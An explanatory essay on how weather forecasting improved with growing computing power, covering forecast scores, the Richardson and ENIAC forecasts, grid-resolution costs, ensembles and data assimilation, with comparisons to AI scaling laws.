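# What the compute-driven progress of weather forecasting says about the limits of AI scaling

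## How forecasts are made and scored, and why they are compared with AI

In numerical weather prediction, a computer program solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid that covers the globe and steps the weather forward from its present state. Weather services have worked this way since the 1950s, and their forecasts have improved steadily while their computing power grew exponentially. According to *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better*, from the mathematics column ThatsMaths, computer power rose tenfold every five years, or a millionfold over thirty. With that increase, forecasts gained about one day of range per decade.

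Artificial intelligence has a similar but shorter history. Developers have trained neural networks with exponentially growing amounts of computation, and the networks' errors have fallen along smooth curves. Nobody knows how long those curves will hold. Weather forecasters have used exponentially growing computing power for some seventy years and check their predictions against the actual weather every day, so their record is good evidence of what such growth brings over the long run. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) applies the parallel to policy, treating the postwar race to build weather computers as a case study for national AI strategy. For forecasting AI itself, the more useful comparison is how much accuracy improves as computing grows.

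### From observation to forecast

A forecast starts with measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million of them available to its physics-based model (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). Most of these come from about 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

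The model needs a value at every grid point, but even 60 million observations leave gaps over oceans, deserts and the poles. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the new observations with a short earlier forecast. The resulting estimate of the atmosphere's present state, called the analysis, supplies the initial conditions for the next forecast.

The model then works out how that state will change. Each grid point has values for wind, pressure, temperature and humidity, and the laws of fluid motion and heat give the rate at which each value is changing. The computer applies those rates over a short time step to get a new state, then repeats the process. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reported that models by then computed about half a billion points per time step. Thunderstorms and turbulence can be smaller than a grid cell,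 so the model represents them with approximate formulas.

Small errors in the initial conditions grow during a run, and a single run doesn't show how reliable it is. So forecasters run an ensemble of many forecasts from slightly different starting states, with small changes to the model's physics. ECMWF (2025) runs 50 members four times a day, each on a 9 km grid with 137 vertical levels, out to 15 days.

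Public forecasts summarise the ensemble. If 15 of the 50 members show rain in a town tomorrow afternoon, the raw chance of rain is 30%, which forecasters may correct for known biases. For tropical cyclones, ECMWF publishes a "strike probability", the chance that the storm will pass within 120 km of a given place during the next 240 hours.

### Keeping score

A simple measure of a forecast is its root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. If a temperature forecast for four towns is off by 1 degree in each, the RMSE is 1 degree. If it is exactly right in three towns and off by 4 degrees in the fourth, the average miss is still 1 degree, but the RMSE is √(16/4) = 2 degrees. Squaring gives large errors more weight, which is usually what people want when judging a weather forecast.

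The same RMSE can reflect a poor forecast in one region and a good one in another, because the weather varies more in some places than in others. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) shows that the largest errors in ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts for 2025 were in high-latitude continental areas. One way to account for regional differences in variability is to compare the forecast with a simple baseline such as persistence, which assumes that nothing will change.

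Another is the anomaly correlation, the standard score for large-scale weather. It looks only at departures from the normal weather for the date and asks whether forecast and observed departures line up. With f for the forecast anomaly and o for the observed one at each point,

anomaly correlation = Σ(f × o) / √(Σf² × Σo²)

In another example with four towns, the observed temperatures differ from normal by +3, −1, −2 and 0 degrees, and the forecast anomalies were +2, +1, −3 and 0. The products of the observed and forecast anomalies add up to 6 − 1 + 6 + 0 = 11, and the squares of each set add up to 14, so the correlation is 11/14, or 79%. Swapping the forecasts for the second and third towns lowers it to 50%. A perfect match scores 100%, and a forecast with no relation to the outcome scores about zero. The score does not depend on the overall size of the forecast anomalies, however. Doubling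 them all in the first case leaves the correlation at 79% but raises the RMSE from 1.2 to 2.5 degrees, so weather centres publish both measures.

Forecasters usually compute the anomaly correlation for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, about 5 km up, where the flow steers the weather below. Bauer and colleagues consider a forecast useful above 60% and highly accurate above 80%. The example above would fall just short of 80%. According to ECMWF's user guide, the predicted positions of large weather systems are no longer useful for forecasting when the correlation is below 60%.

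A third kind of score measures how many days ahead a model's forecasts stay above one of these thresholds. If a model scores 85% at day 6 and 75% at day 7, it falls below 80% at about day 6.5. An upgraded version that falls below 80% at day 6.8 has gained 0.3 days of lead time. Most long-run claims about forecast skill are stated as gains of this kind. Some years' weather is easier to predict than others', so ECMWF also scores forecasts made with the older, unchanging system behind ERA5, its standard reanalysis (a record of past weather rebuilt with one fixed model). Changes that appear in both sets of scores are mostly due to the weather, and any remaining change in the current system's scores is mostly due to upgrades.

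### A day per decade

Bauer and colleagues estimate that forecasts 3 to 10 days ahead improved by about one day per decade over some forty years. The 6-day forecast of 2015, for example, was as accurate as the 5-day forecast of 2005. The pace held for some time after 2015. Rabier's slides in *50 years of ECMWF* show the day-7 forecast of 2020 matching the day-5 forecast of 2000.

ECMWF's headline score for its main single forecast is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation falls below 80%. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that this score is consistently high but shows no clear recent improvement. It attributes this partly to year-to-year variation in the weather and partly to single forecasts having improved somewhat less than ensembles. Other measures show clear progress. The RMSE of the six-day forecast reached its lowest value yet in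 both hemispheres, and in the northern hemisphere it fell even though persistence did worse than before. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that an upgrade in November 2024 brought the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores of any single upgrade since 2011.

The 60% line gives a rougher check. According to Lynch (2010), in *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, the single forecast reached it at around day 8 in 2010. ECMWF's guide, with charts for the year to June 2024, puts the crossing at day 8 or 9 for the single forecast and around day 10 for the ensemble average. These are round numbers and don't prove a slowdown, but anyone who quotes "a day per decade" for recent years should say which forecast and score they mean.

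Newer weather models are neural networks trained on past weather. In Haiden and colleagues' evaluation, these learned models led ECMWF's physics-based model by about a third of a forecast day, which is a little over three years of progress at the historical pace. ECMWF has since upgraded both kinds of model, in May 2026.

### Richardson and the ENIAC

In 1904, before there were electronic computers, the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes wrote that rational forecasting requires knowing the present state of the atmosphere well enough and the laws by which one state turns into the next. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate a forecast by hand while serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War. He divided the air over central Europe into columns and calculated the initial changes in two of them. His result was a rise in surface pressure of 145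 hPa in six hours, but the actual pressure hardly changed.

Richardson's arithmetic was sound. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) describes a computer reconstruction that produced almost exactly his figure from his data. When a filter removed the imbalance between pressure and wind in the starting data, the predicted pressure change shrank to less than 1 hPa. The forecast failed because of the starting data, and more calculation of the same kind would not have fixed it.

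More calculation was impractical anyway. Richardson (1922), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, wrote that the work took "the best part of six weeks". Lynch, in a later chapter on that book, argues that it more likely took about two years at ten hours a week. Richardson estimated that 64,000 people with calculating aids could just keep up with the weather of the whole globe. He imagined them in a huge theatre, with a conductor shining coloured lights on those who ran ahead or fell behind.

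In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, working with the mathematician John von Neumann, borrowed the ENIAC, a 30-ton army computer in Maryland, to forecast the weather. Charney had found a way to remove from the equations the fast waves that had spoiled Richardson's result. To make the problem small enough for the machine, the team treated the atmosphere as a single layer on a grid of 19 by 16 points. In 33 days and nights they produced four 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so they were "just able to keep pace with the weather". The team counted a million multiplications and divisions and 100,000 punch cards for the four forecasts, according to History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather*. Two years later von Neumann's own machine at Princeton made the same prediction in five minutes. *The ENIAC Forecasts*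 (Lynch, 2008) reports that the main calculation took about 30 milliseconds when repeated on a laptop.

Lynch's assessment of the forecasts depends on the score. By RMSE, persistence beat the computer in three of the four cases, though two were nearly ties. By a score for gradients, which matter more to a meteorologist because they are related to the winds, all four forecasts had some skill and three were substantially better than persistence.

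The early gains from computing power also depended heavily on having equations the machines could handle. American forecasters had a computer model in routine operation in 1955, and by 1960 it was starting to outperform human forecasters, according to Yang. They had first tried more elaborate equations, which did poorly, and went back to the single-layer model. Britain's Met Office preferred the elaborate equations from the start, while it was still borrowing a university's computer at weekends. It got its own machine in 1959 and began issuing routine computer forecasts in 1965. Britain was partly unlucky, because the simple model suited the weather of the eastern United States better than the Atlantic weather that reaches Britain.

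### What a scaling law is

AI researchers have a compact way to describe returns to computing power. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, over many rounds, so that its error on a task falls. For a language model the task is usually to predict the next piece of a text. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, is the training compute. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many such training runs, and in its simplest form it is a power law:

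L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. The constant b sets how fast the error falls.

Suppose b = 0.05, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, and a model's error is 3.0. Ten times more compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which reduces it to 2.67. The next two tenfold increases reduce it to 2.38 and then 2.12. Each one removes about 11% of the remaining error. Halving the error takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. The computer power used in weather forecasting grew by about that much in thirty years.

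The weather record can be put in similar terms. Computing power grew tenfold every five years and forecasts gained a day of range every ten, which works out to half a day per tenfold increase in computing power. But this is a ratio between two trends, and nobody has shown that one produced the other. Satellites, better data assimilation and better physics arrived over the same decades, and some of them would have improved forecasts even without faster computers. The AI formula is limited too, because it describes prediction error, and a drop from 2.67 to 2.38 does not by itself show which new tasks a model can do.

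The comparison raises two questions. How much of the improvement came from extra computing power rather than from other changes made alongside it, and at what point does more computing power stop helping? Theoretical studies suggest a possible answer to the second question for weather, which in the middle latitudes may be predictable for only about two weeks or a little longer, however good the model. The power law above has no such limit, so under it the error would keep falling by 11% at a time indefinitely.

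## Finer grids and ensembles: what the extra computing power was spent on

Weather centres have used their extra computing power mainly to make the grid finer and to run each forecast many times, as an ensemble. Bauer (2024), in *What if?*, calls finer grids a leading driver of better forecasts and notes that ensembles now use most of the computing. ECMWF has published the gains from several of its upgrades, so they can be compared with the extra computing used.

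### The cost of a finer grid

Halving the horizontal spacing of a grid quadruples the number of columns of air over the globe. It also shortens the time step. In a simple scheme no signal may cross more than about one grid cell per step, because otherwise errors grow until the forecast breaks down. Cells half as wide therefore need steps half as long. Four times the columns and twice the steps make 8 times the work, or 16 times if the number of vertical levels doubles as well. As a formula,

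work ∝ number of levels / (grid spacing)³

ECMWF's first operational model, in 1979, had a grid spacing of 210 km and 15 levels, according to Lopez and Rodwell's *Forty years of medium-range forecasting*. By 2016 the spacing was 9 km, or 23.3 times finer. Refining the horizontal grid and shortening the time step in proportion multiplied the computation by about 12,700, the cube of 23.3. The increase to 137 levels brings the factor to about 116,000.

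Computing power grew by much more than that. At a tenfold gain every five years, it would have increased by a factor of about 25 million from 1979 to 2016. By this rough count, the increase was about 200 times what the finer grid needed, which left the rest for ensembles, data assimilation and more detailed physics.

The cube rule holds up fairly well in practice. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran ICON, a German weather and climate model, with 75-second steps at 10 km and 10-second steps at 1.25 km. The finer grid has 64 times as many cells and needs 7.5 times as many steps, where the rule gives 8, so the work rises 480 times instead of 512.

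### Methods that made finer grids affordable

Pressure disturbances known as gravity waves can cross the atmosphere at about 300 metres per second, and the strongest jet-stream winds reach about 100. On a 9 km grid, a simple scheme would need time steps of 30 seconds or less to keep up with the waves, and 90 seconds or less for the winds, but ECMWF uses steps of 450 seconds.

Two methods make the long steps possible. A semi-implicit scheme calculates the terms that drive the fast waves partly from the still unknown state at the end of the step. Finding that state requires solving an equation for the whole globe, but the waves then no longer limit the step, which can grow from 30 seconds to 90. A semi-Lagrangian scheme removes the limit set by the wind. For each grid point, it traces the air back to where it was when the step began and uses the values there, so air can cross several cells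 in one step. Together the two methods allow steps about 15 times longer, but each step takes more computation, so the net saving is smaller.

Long time steps also reduce accuracy somewhat, because the semi-implicit scheme slows the fast waves by an amount that depends on the step's length. Until 2020, part of ECMWF's data assimilation used 900-second steps and another part used 450-second steps, so the same waves travelled at different speeds in the two. Using 450-second steps in both clearly improved analyses and forecasts of the stratosphere.

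Solving the semi-implicit equation point by point would take a lot of computation. In April 1983 ECMWF replaced its plain grid model with a spectral one, which describes each field as a sum of smooth waves around the globe. In that form the global equation splits into many small ones, and horizontal gradients become simple multiplications. Wedi's *The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS)* describes how the program then converts the fields back to the grid, where it calculates how the air moves and applies the physics. The program converts the fields to the grid and back at every time step. The spectral method sped up the model mainly by making the semi-implicit scheme quick to compute, so it has no separate speed-up figure.

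Changes to the grid layout also saved computing power. On a plain latitude-longitude grid, every row has the same number of points, so the points crowd together near the poles. Weather models use fewer points in the rows closer to the poles to keep the spacing roughly even. A row at latitude φ then needs only cos φ times as many points as the equator. This averages 2/π, or 64%, over all rows, so thinning removes about a third of the points. In 2016 ECMWF adopted a grid with a new arrangement of rows that needed 25% less computing power than the older layout for the same set of waves, according to Hólm, Forbes and colleagues in *New model cycle brings higher resolution*.

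Since May 2021 ECMWF has also stored most numbers in its forecast model in 32 bits instead of 64. This left forecast accuracy about the same and freed about 40% of the computing power, according to ECMWF's *Forecast upgrade innovates on single precision and ensemble resolution*. Rounding errors grow in a chaotic system, but they start out much smaller than the errors in the observations. In a test on Hurricane Laura, the 32-bit and 64-bit storm tracks differed from each other much less than the tracks within the ensemble did.

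ECMWF used the computation it saved by switching to 32 bits to raise the ensemble from 91 to 137 levels. The extra levels took 50% more work, but the switch had cut computation to 60% of its old level, so the larger ensemble still fitted the old computing budget. Rodwell, Diamantakis and colleagues report in *IFS upgrade provides more skilful ensemble forecasts* that most of the ensemble's scores above the surface improved by 0.5–2%, and stratospheric temperature improved by 5–20%. AI researchers would call the switch to 32 bits algorithmic progress, since it gives the same forecast with less computation.

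### What a finer grid can show

A weather model can only represent features that span at least several grid cells. With a grid spacing of 210 km, it misses most fronts and turns the Alps into a low, smooth bump. At 9 km, it can represent fronts, coastlines, large valleys and the cores of many tropical cyclones. It needs a spacing below about 4 km to represent thunderstorms.

Weather models use formulas called parametrisations for processes too small for the grid to resolve. The formulas estimate how these processes, on average, change the temperature, moisture and wind in a grid cell. They cover sunlight and heat radiation, the growth of cloud droplets, turbulence and the drag of small hills.

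A finer grid can make these formulas fit badly without making them unnecessary. Bauer and colleagues describe a "grey zone" of grid spacings where a model resolves some of the rising air in a storm but not all of it. The usual formulas fit badly there because they assume that the grid resolves none of it. Bauer and colleagues expected some small plumes inside storms to need formulas even at 1 km, and they thought it unclear whether kilometre grids would improve skill at all lead times.

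Shallow clouds, those less than about 3 km deep, need a still finer grid of 10 to 100 metres, according to *SD3* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). By the cube rule, going from 1.5 km to 100 metres takes about 3,400 times the computing, and going to 10 metres takes about 3.4 million times. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, those grids are roughly 18 and 33 years away.

### What single upgrades gained

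In ECMWF's first forty years, the range of its skilful forecasts grew from three days to nearly seven. ECMWF's *Forty years of advancing global numerical weather prediction* gives finer grids as one of the reasons.

In March 2016 ECMWF refined the grid of its single forecast from 16 km to 9 km and that of its ensemble to 18 km. According to Hólm and colleagues, errors for most upper-air quantities fell by 2–3%, and the headline score gained about two hours of lead time. ECMWF's public announcement, *New forecast model cycle brings highest-ever resolution*, put the gain for Europe at up to half a day. That figure fits the best result, a gain of more than 12 hours for ensemble forecasts of temperature near the ground in Europe, which came mostly from smaller errors along coasts.

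By the cube rule, going from 16 km to 9 km takes 5.6 times as much computing. A two-hour gain from that increase works out to a little under three hours per tenfold increase in computing, compared with about twelve in the long-run record. The 2016 figure covers only one score and one upgrade, and it overstates the finer grid's contribution because the same upgrade included a finer data assimilation system and better use of satellite data.

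The 2023 upgrade makes it easier to separate the grid from everything else. ECMWF refined the ensemble from 18 km to 9 km, at about eight times the cost, but left the grid of the single forecast alone. Both received the same new physics and better initial conditions. Lang, Schepers and Rodwell, in *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions*, report these changes:

| Forecasts of | Ensemble (18 km to 9 km) | Single forecast (9 km before and after) |
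|---|---|---|
| Upper-air weather | 1–3% better | 1–3% better |
| Tropical cyclone position | errors up to 10% smaller | about the same |
| Tropical cyclone core pressure | errors about 20% smaller | about the same |

The upper-air gains were similar with and without a finer grid, so the grid probably contributed little to them. The cyclone gains appeared only in the ensemble, which got the finer grid. A cyclone has a small core with steep changes in pressure, and an 18 km grid flattens it. The coarser model also moved cyclones too slowly, which put them in the wrong place. Ensemble forecasts of surface weather, such as temperature, wind and rain, improved by 2–6%, and ECMWF's *Model upgrade increases skill and unifies medium-range resolutions* credits the ensemble's new grid with the largest improvements overall.

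A finer grid therefore helps most where the weather depends on small features, such as coasts, mountains and storm cores. The headline score measures large-scale patterns at an altitude of 5 km, and a 9 km grid was already more than fine enough to represent them.

### Kilometre-scale models

Several groups have run global models at spacings of 1 to 4 km. They usually measure speed in simulated days per day of computing. Klocke and colleagues compare models by using the cube rule to estimate how fast each would run at 1.25 km on the same machine. The last figure in the table comes from applying the same rule to SD3, a model from the Chinese company TianJi.

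| Model | Spacing | Hardware | Simulated days per day | Same, rescaled to 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICAM | 3.5 km | 26% of Fugaku (Japan) | about 365 | 17 |
| SCREAM | 3.25 km | 32,768 GPUs of Frontier (US) | 458 | 26 |
| ICON | 1.25 km | 20,480 GPUs of JUPITER (Germany) | 146 | 146 |
| SD3 | 1.5 km | 24,576 GPUs (China) | 206 | 119 |

GPUs are chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and AI developers also use them to train neural networks. Liang and colleagues present SD3 as faster than ICON, and its raw speed was higher, but ICON simulated finer cells and included the ocean, vegetation and the carbon cycle. However, SD3 ran on GPUs with less than half the memory bandwidth of ICON's, which matters a lot for this kind of program.

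At ICON's speed a ten-day forecast would take about 1.6 hours, fast enough to be useful. But it would occupy most of one of the largest computers in Europe, and 50 such forecasts would take more than three days. Adding chips helps less and less, because each chip gets a smaller piece of the globe and spends more of its time exchanging data with the others. Ten times as many chips made ICON only 4.5 times faster.

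Weather centres have much smaller machines than Frontier. Bauer lists ECMWF's at 28 petaflops sustained (28 million billion operations per second) and Frontier at 1,206, about 43 times as much. He estimates that a kilometre-scale ensemble would need more than 100 times as much computing power as the present one. In a talk about a decade ago, reported in The Next Platform's *Large-Scale Weather Prediction at the Edge of Moore's Law*, ECMWF's research director, Erland Källén, said he expected the centre's member states to pay for no more than about 20 megawatts of electricity, and gave a 5 km ensemble by 2025 as the key goal. In 2025 the ensemble was still at 9 km.

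Since August 2023 ECMWF has run a daily global forecast at 4.4 km for the European Union's Destination Earth programme, and the results so far fit the pattern of the upgrades. According to ECMWF's *DestinE Weather-Induced Extremes Digital Twin improves the forecasts of tropical cyclones*, the 4.4 km model forecast the intensity of rapidly strengthening tropical cyclones and certain episodes of extreme rain better than the 9 km model did. In another ECMWF comparison, the 4.4 km model did better than AIFS, the centre's learned weather model, on wind in complex terrain and on rainfall there in every season except summer. AIFS did better on rainfall over flat land and on cold temperatures everywhere.

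These fine models still start from coarser initial conditions. Gascón Salvador, Maier-Gerber and colleagues started the 4.4 km forecasts from ECMWF's operational analysis, as Liang and colleagues did with SD3. Bauer considers data assimilation at 1 km impossible for now, partly for lack of computing power and partly because current methods can't handle the fast, irregular processes at that scale.

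TianJi saves some computation by stretching its grid. Since 2021 it has issued ten-day forecasts twice a day with cells of about 2.5 km over China and 6 km on average worldwide. Its skill with large-scale weather comes instead from steering the model towards a weighted blend of physics-based forecasts and the output of AI models. With this steering, a 12 km version kept an anomaly correlation above 60% at day 10 in the northern hemisphere, averaged over 730 forecasts, and beat ECMWF's physics-based model at every lead time.

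### Why forecasters run many forecasts

Extra chips lose much of their benefit when they all work on one forecast, but hardly any when each group of chips runs its own. Källén said he would like an ensemble of hundreds of members and that running them in parallel was not a huge challenge; the obstacle was the amount of computing required.

Errors in the initial conditions grow faster on some days than on others, and the members should differ by about as much as the real uncertainty on the day. ECMWF makes them differ in three ways:

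- It runs its data assimilation 50 times with slightly altered inputs, which gives 50 plausible starting states.
- It adds disturbances with the shapes that grow fastest over the first days of a forecast.
- It varies the physics at random during each run. An older method multiplies the combined effect of the parametrisations by a random factor. Since the upgrade of November 2024 ECMWF has instead varied uncertain quantities inside the individual formulas, in all its ensembles.

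A simple model shows what averaging the members does. Suppose the ensemble is ideal, so that the real weather behaves like one more member picked at random. Let σ² be the variance of the members around the average of a very large ensemble. One member and the real weather each scatter around that average, so the squared difference between them is 2σ² on average. The mean of M members has a smaller expected squared error:

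σ² × (1 + 1/M)

With 50 members, the mean squared error of the ensemble average is 1.02σ², and its RMSE is 29% lower than a single member's. This is a far larger cut than the 2–3% from the 2016 grid upgrade. The 29% figure overstates the ensemble's benefit in the first few days, because an unperturbed forecast starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere and does better than a typical member. The ensemble's advantage over the unperturbed forecast starts small and grows towards 29% as the forecasts lose skill.

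Forecasters can also use the formula to test an ensemble. If the ensemble is large, the RMSE of its mean should almost equal σ, the spread of its members. If the error is larger than the spread, the ensemble is overconfident. In cyclone forecasts, the 2016 upgrade reduced the errors in core pressure and increased the spread, which had been too small. ECMWF points out that matching on average is not enough, because an ensemble with the same spread every day could match the average error and still give no warning of an unusually uncertain day. So ECMWF also checks whether errors are larger on the days and in the regions where the spread is larger.

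The ensemble mean lowers the error by smoothing out whatever the members disagree on, and that often includes the extremes people most need to know about. If half the members put a deep storm over Ireland and half put it over Denmark, the mean shows two weak storms, which no member predicts.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters use the full set of ensemble members for extremes. The simplest score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% chance of rain scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, and lower is better. Over many days, the score is best when it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and when the forecasts are as close to 0 or 100% as the evidence allows.

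For a quantity such as temperature, weather centres use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For an ensemble it comes to

CRPS = average distance between members and observation − ½ × average distance between members

The second term averages over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Suppose four members predict 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees and the observed temperature is 13. Their average error is 2 degrees and the average distance between them is 2.5 degrees. The score is the average error minus half that distance, or 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 degrees. If they predict 4, 10, 16 and 22 degrees, the ensemble mean is still exactly right, but the score worsens to 6 − 3.75 = 2.25 degrees. If all four predict 16, the spread is zero and the score is the error of 3 degrees. A single forecast is scored the same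 way, so the CRPS can compare it with a whole ensemble in degrees.

### How many members

In the ideal ensemble above, the expected CRPS contains the factor 1 + 1/M. Ten members score 10% worse than an infinite number would, 50 score 2% worse and 100 score 1% worse, so the first few dozen members bring most of the benefit. With eight times the computing power, a centre with 50 members could run 400, which would improve the score by about 1.7%. Alternatively, it could halve the grid spacing. ECMWF did this in 2023 and its surface scores improved by 2–6%, though other changes contributed to the gain. For everyday weather, a finer grid still looks like the better use of extra computing power once an ensemble has 50 members.

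Larger ensembles are more likely to include rare events. If a destructive storm has a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 members shows it. That chance falls to 37% with 100 members and 2% with 400. More members also make the estimated probabilities of common events more precise. If the true risk of rain is 30%, the estimate from 50 members will typically be 6 or 7 percentage points too high or too low by chance alone, compared with about 2 points for 400 members.

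Extra members also help more at long lead times, because little of the weather is still predictable and the ensemble mean has to pick out a faint signal from a lot of noise. If only 5% of the variation is predictable, going from 51 to 101 members raises the expected correlation of the mean with the real weather from 0.19 to about 0.21. If half is predictable, the correlation rises only from 0.700 to 0.704. In 2023 ECMWF went from 51 to 101 members for its forecasts out to 46 days, and began running them daily instead of twice a week. Lang and colleagues attribute substantial gains in skill to the larger and more frequent ensemble, and only small ones to the new model physics.

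### One sharp forecast or fifty

With the computing power it uses to run 50 members at 9 km, a centre could run a single forecast at about 2.4 km, by the cube rule, which is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. That forecast would be more realistic but would give no indication of whether to trust it. It could simulate a cyclone's eye well and still put the landfall in the wrong place. The 50 members give a probability of landfall for each stretch of coast, which people can use to plan. An emergency manager might order an evacuation at 20%, while a farmer might wait for 70% before acting.

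ECMWF has moved towards ensemble forecasting. From 1992 to 2023, according to ECMWF, it ran a single forecast on a fine grid alongside an ensemble on a coarser one. After 2023 both used the same grid, and the single forecast was practically a duplicate of the ensemble's unperturbed member until the May 2026 upgrade removed the duplication.

Ensembles also no longer need so much computing power. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a 50-member learned ensemble trained directly to lower the CRPS. It beat ECMWF's 9 km ensemble by 5–20% on most upper-air variables, and one version used a grid about ten times coarser.

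## Observations and data assimilation: better starting points for the forecast

A forecast that starts from the wrong weather, as Richardson's did, goes wrong even on a fine grid. Weather centres can't measure all of the starting state. *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* puts the number of values that ECMWF's system has to set at around a billion. The system takes in 60 million observations a day, or about 30 million per 12-hour period, which is roughly one for every 30 values.

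The observations are also uneven and often indirect. Most weather balloons go up from land, and most land is in the Northern Hemisphere. Satellites cover the whole globe, but they measure radiance, the strength of the infrared or microwave radiation that reaches them. A radiance depends on the temperature and moisture of a layer of air several kilometres deep, so many states of the atmosphere can produce the same reading.

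The centre therefore has to infer the state, and it relies heavily on the short earlier forecast (the background). Simmons (2003) reports in *Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction* that, over six hours, the background forecast typically changed the height of the 500 hPa level by at least ten times as much, in mean-square terms, as the correction that new observations then made.

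### Weighing a forecast against a measurement

Suppose the background gives 12 degrees for a town and a thermometer there reads 15. From past errors, the centre knows that the background is typically off by 1 degree and the thermometer by 2, partly because one street can be warmer than the area around it. The error variances are the squares of these, 1 and 4. The best estimate weights each value by the other's variance:

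(4 × 12 + 1 × 15) / (4 + 1) = 12.6 degrees

The analysis lies a fifth of the way from the forecast to the reading. Its error variance is (4 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, lower than that of either source, so even a poor instrument helps. Ten independent thermometers of the same quality would reduce the variance to 0.29.

The same answer comes from finding the temperature T that minimises a cost function, which adds up the squared distances from the two sources, each divided by its error variance:

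J(T) = ½ (T − 12)² / 1 + ½ (T − 15)² / 4

For the whole atmosphere, the cost function has the same two parts:

J(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − b) + ½ (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x))

Here x is the list of a billion values that describe a possible state of the atmosphere, b is the background and y is the list of observations. The first term grows as the state moves away from the background, and the second grows as it moves away from the observations. The analysis is the x that makes the sum of the two terms smallest.

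The matrix B holds the variances of the background errors and the correlations between them. The correlations let an observation correct places where nobody measured anything. Suppose a second town has no thermometer, and its background errors are as large as the first town's and correlate with them at 0.5. When the method raises the first town's temperature by 0.6 degrees, it raises the second's by 0.3. The full matrix would have a billion rows and a billion columns, which is far too large to store, so centres have to approximate it.

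R does the same for observation errors, including errors that several channels of one instrument share. H, the observation operator, calculates what each instrument would have measured if the state were x. For a thermometer, it interpolates between grid points. For a satellite, it calculates the radiance that air with the given temperature and moisture would emit. The centre can then compare this directly with the measured radiance, without first converting the measurement into a temperature.

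### Methods that opened up satellite data

In its early years ECMWF used optimal interpolation, which applies the weighted average above to one small region at a time. This kept each calculation small but could leave jumps where the regions met. The method also worked poorly with observations that were not simple functions of the model's variables, such as satellite radiances, so centres first converted radiances into temperature profiles. Radiances alone can't determine a profile, so centres filled in the rest from average weather statistics, whose errors entered the analysis. At most centres, according to ECMWF, these profiles had at best a neutral effect on forecasts.

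Three-dimensional variational assimilation, or 3D-Var, minimises the full cost function for the whole globe at once. The US weather service adopted it in 1995 and ECMWF in 1996. The computer has to search for the minimum in many small steps, but the centre can use radiances directly because H is part of the cost function. 3D-Var treats all observations in a period as if they were made at the same moment, and it uses the forecast model only to produce the background.

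In November 1997 ECMWF moved to 4D-Var, which adds time. The second term of the cost function now compares each observation with a forecast for the time of that observation:

½ Σ (yₜ − Hₜ(Mₜ(x)))ᵀ Rₜ⁻¹ (yₜ − Hₜ(Mₜ(x)))

Mₜ is the forecast model run from the start of the period to time t. The analysis is the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations over a 6-hour period, later extended to 12 hours. This method helped most with satellite and aircraft observations, because they are made at irregular times. The analysis also obeys the model's equations, which largely prevents the false pressure waves that ruined Richardson's forecast.

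4D-Var needs far more computation than 3D-Var. Each search step runs the model forward through the period, then runs a companion program, the adjoint, backward to find how each starting value should change. Counting both runs, 50 steps over a 12-hour period add up to 50 simulated days, five times the length of a ten-day forecast. This was too much computation even for ECMWF's faster computers, so it adopted an "incremental" version, which runs the full model only a few times and does most of the search with a simplified model on a coarser grid. After an upgrade in 2000, the forecast grid was just under 40 km and the search grid about 125 km. By the cube rule, each search step needed about a thirtieth of the computation it would have needed on the forecast grid.

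Simmons lists the ten upgrades between 1997 and early 2003 that did most to reduce errors in ECMWF's one-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height. The table shows the reductions that ECMWF measured in trials for six of them, and the total for all ten.

| Date | Main changes | Northern Hemisphere (m) | Southern Hemisphere (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 4D-Var | 0.47 | 1.77 |
| May 1999 | Direct use of radiances from two microwave instruments | 0.22 | 0.90 |
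| October 1999 | New background error statistics, satellite winds, better physics | 1.49 | 2.31 |
| June 2000 | New error variances, more satellite data, better physics | 0.57 | 1.94 |
| September 2000 | 12-hour period for 4D-Var | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| November 2000 | Finer grids for forecast and analysis | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All ten upgrades | | 5.29 | 9.88 |

The upgrade to finer grids, the clearest use of computing power for resolution, accounts for 15% of the total in the north and 7% in the south. Most of the other upgrades changed how the system used observations, though several also improved the model's physics.

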